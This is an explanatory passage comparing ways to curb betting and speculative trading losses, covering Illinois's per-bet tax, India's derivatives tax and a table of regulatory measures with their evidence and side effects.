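A tax can reduce betting by making it more expensive, but the effect depends on what the government taxes. Most American states take a share of sportsbooks' revenue. A sportsbook can pay this tax out of its profits or pass it on to bettors through worse odds and smaller bonuses.

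Illinois has also taxed each bet since July 2025. Sportsbooks pay 25 cents on each of their first 20 million bets a year and 50 cents on each one after that. DraftKings and FanDuel responded by charging customers 50 cents per bet, which adds 5% to the cost of a $10 bet and 0.25% to the cost of a $200 bet. Someone who makes 40 micro-bets of $10 pays $20 in fees, on top of an average loss of about $18, while someone who bets the same $400 on one game pays 50 cents in fees.

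A charge per bet discourages rapid betting, which is useful if the main concern is self-control. But it also gives customers a reason to make fewer, larger bets, or to switch to Kalshi, which doesn't pay the Illinois tax.

India's experience suggests that a modest tax doesn't discourage committed traders for long. Individuals paid 35% more derivatives tax in the year to March 2026 than in the previous year, yet their options trading grew. SEBI's rules came into force so soon after the tax rise that their effects are hard to separate.

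If a tax makes customers stop betting, they save money, but those who can't stop lose even more than before. The tax may therefore be hardest on the people it is meant to protect, unless the government spends the revenue on helping them.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Mechanism | Evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary options ban | Removes the product | FCA forecast savings of up to £17 million a year | Some buyers may turn to unlicensed sellers |
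| Leverage cap | Makes each bet smaller | US cap cut high-leverage traders' losses by 40% | Customers move offshore or to similar products |
| India's weekly options curbs | Fewer expiries, larger contracts | Fewer traders, but trading volume recovered | Larger minimum bets |
| Loss warning | Corrects overoptimism | Indian trading kept growing | Customers learn to ignore it |
| Voluntary deposit limit | Lets customers restrain themselves | No clear fall in losses in a Nordic trial | May delay stronger protection |
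| Compulsory stake or loss limit | Caps each bet or monthly losses | Large fall in possible roulette losses in Britain | Restricts people who can afford to lose |
| Affordability check | Finds customers in financial trouble | Little evidence so far on harm | Loss of privacy |
| Self-exclusion | Blocks people who ask to be blocked | Most British users report gambling less | Some may turn to unlicensed sites |
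| Taker fee | Makes small, fast trades unprofitable | Bots still made 55–62% of volume in Polymarket's fastest contracts | Slow traders pay too |
| Order delay | Gives makers time to withdraw old offers | Effect on ordinary traders unclear | Takers can't cancel while they wait |
| Batch auction | Makes traders compete on price instead of speed | Ending speed races could cut trading costs by 17% | Everyone waits |
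| Average settlement price | Weakens last-second manipulation | Suspected manipulators' profits fell from $7.4 million to $8,000 | Contract is harder to understand |
| Tax on bets or trades | Raises the price | Indian options trading grew despite a higher tax | People who can't stop lose more |
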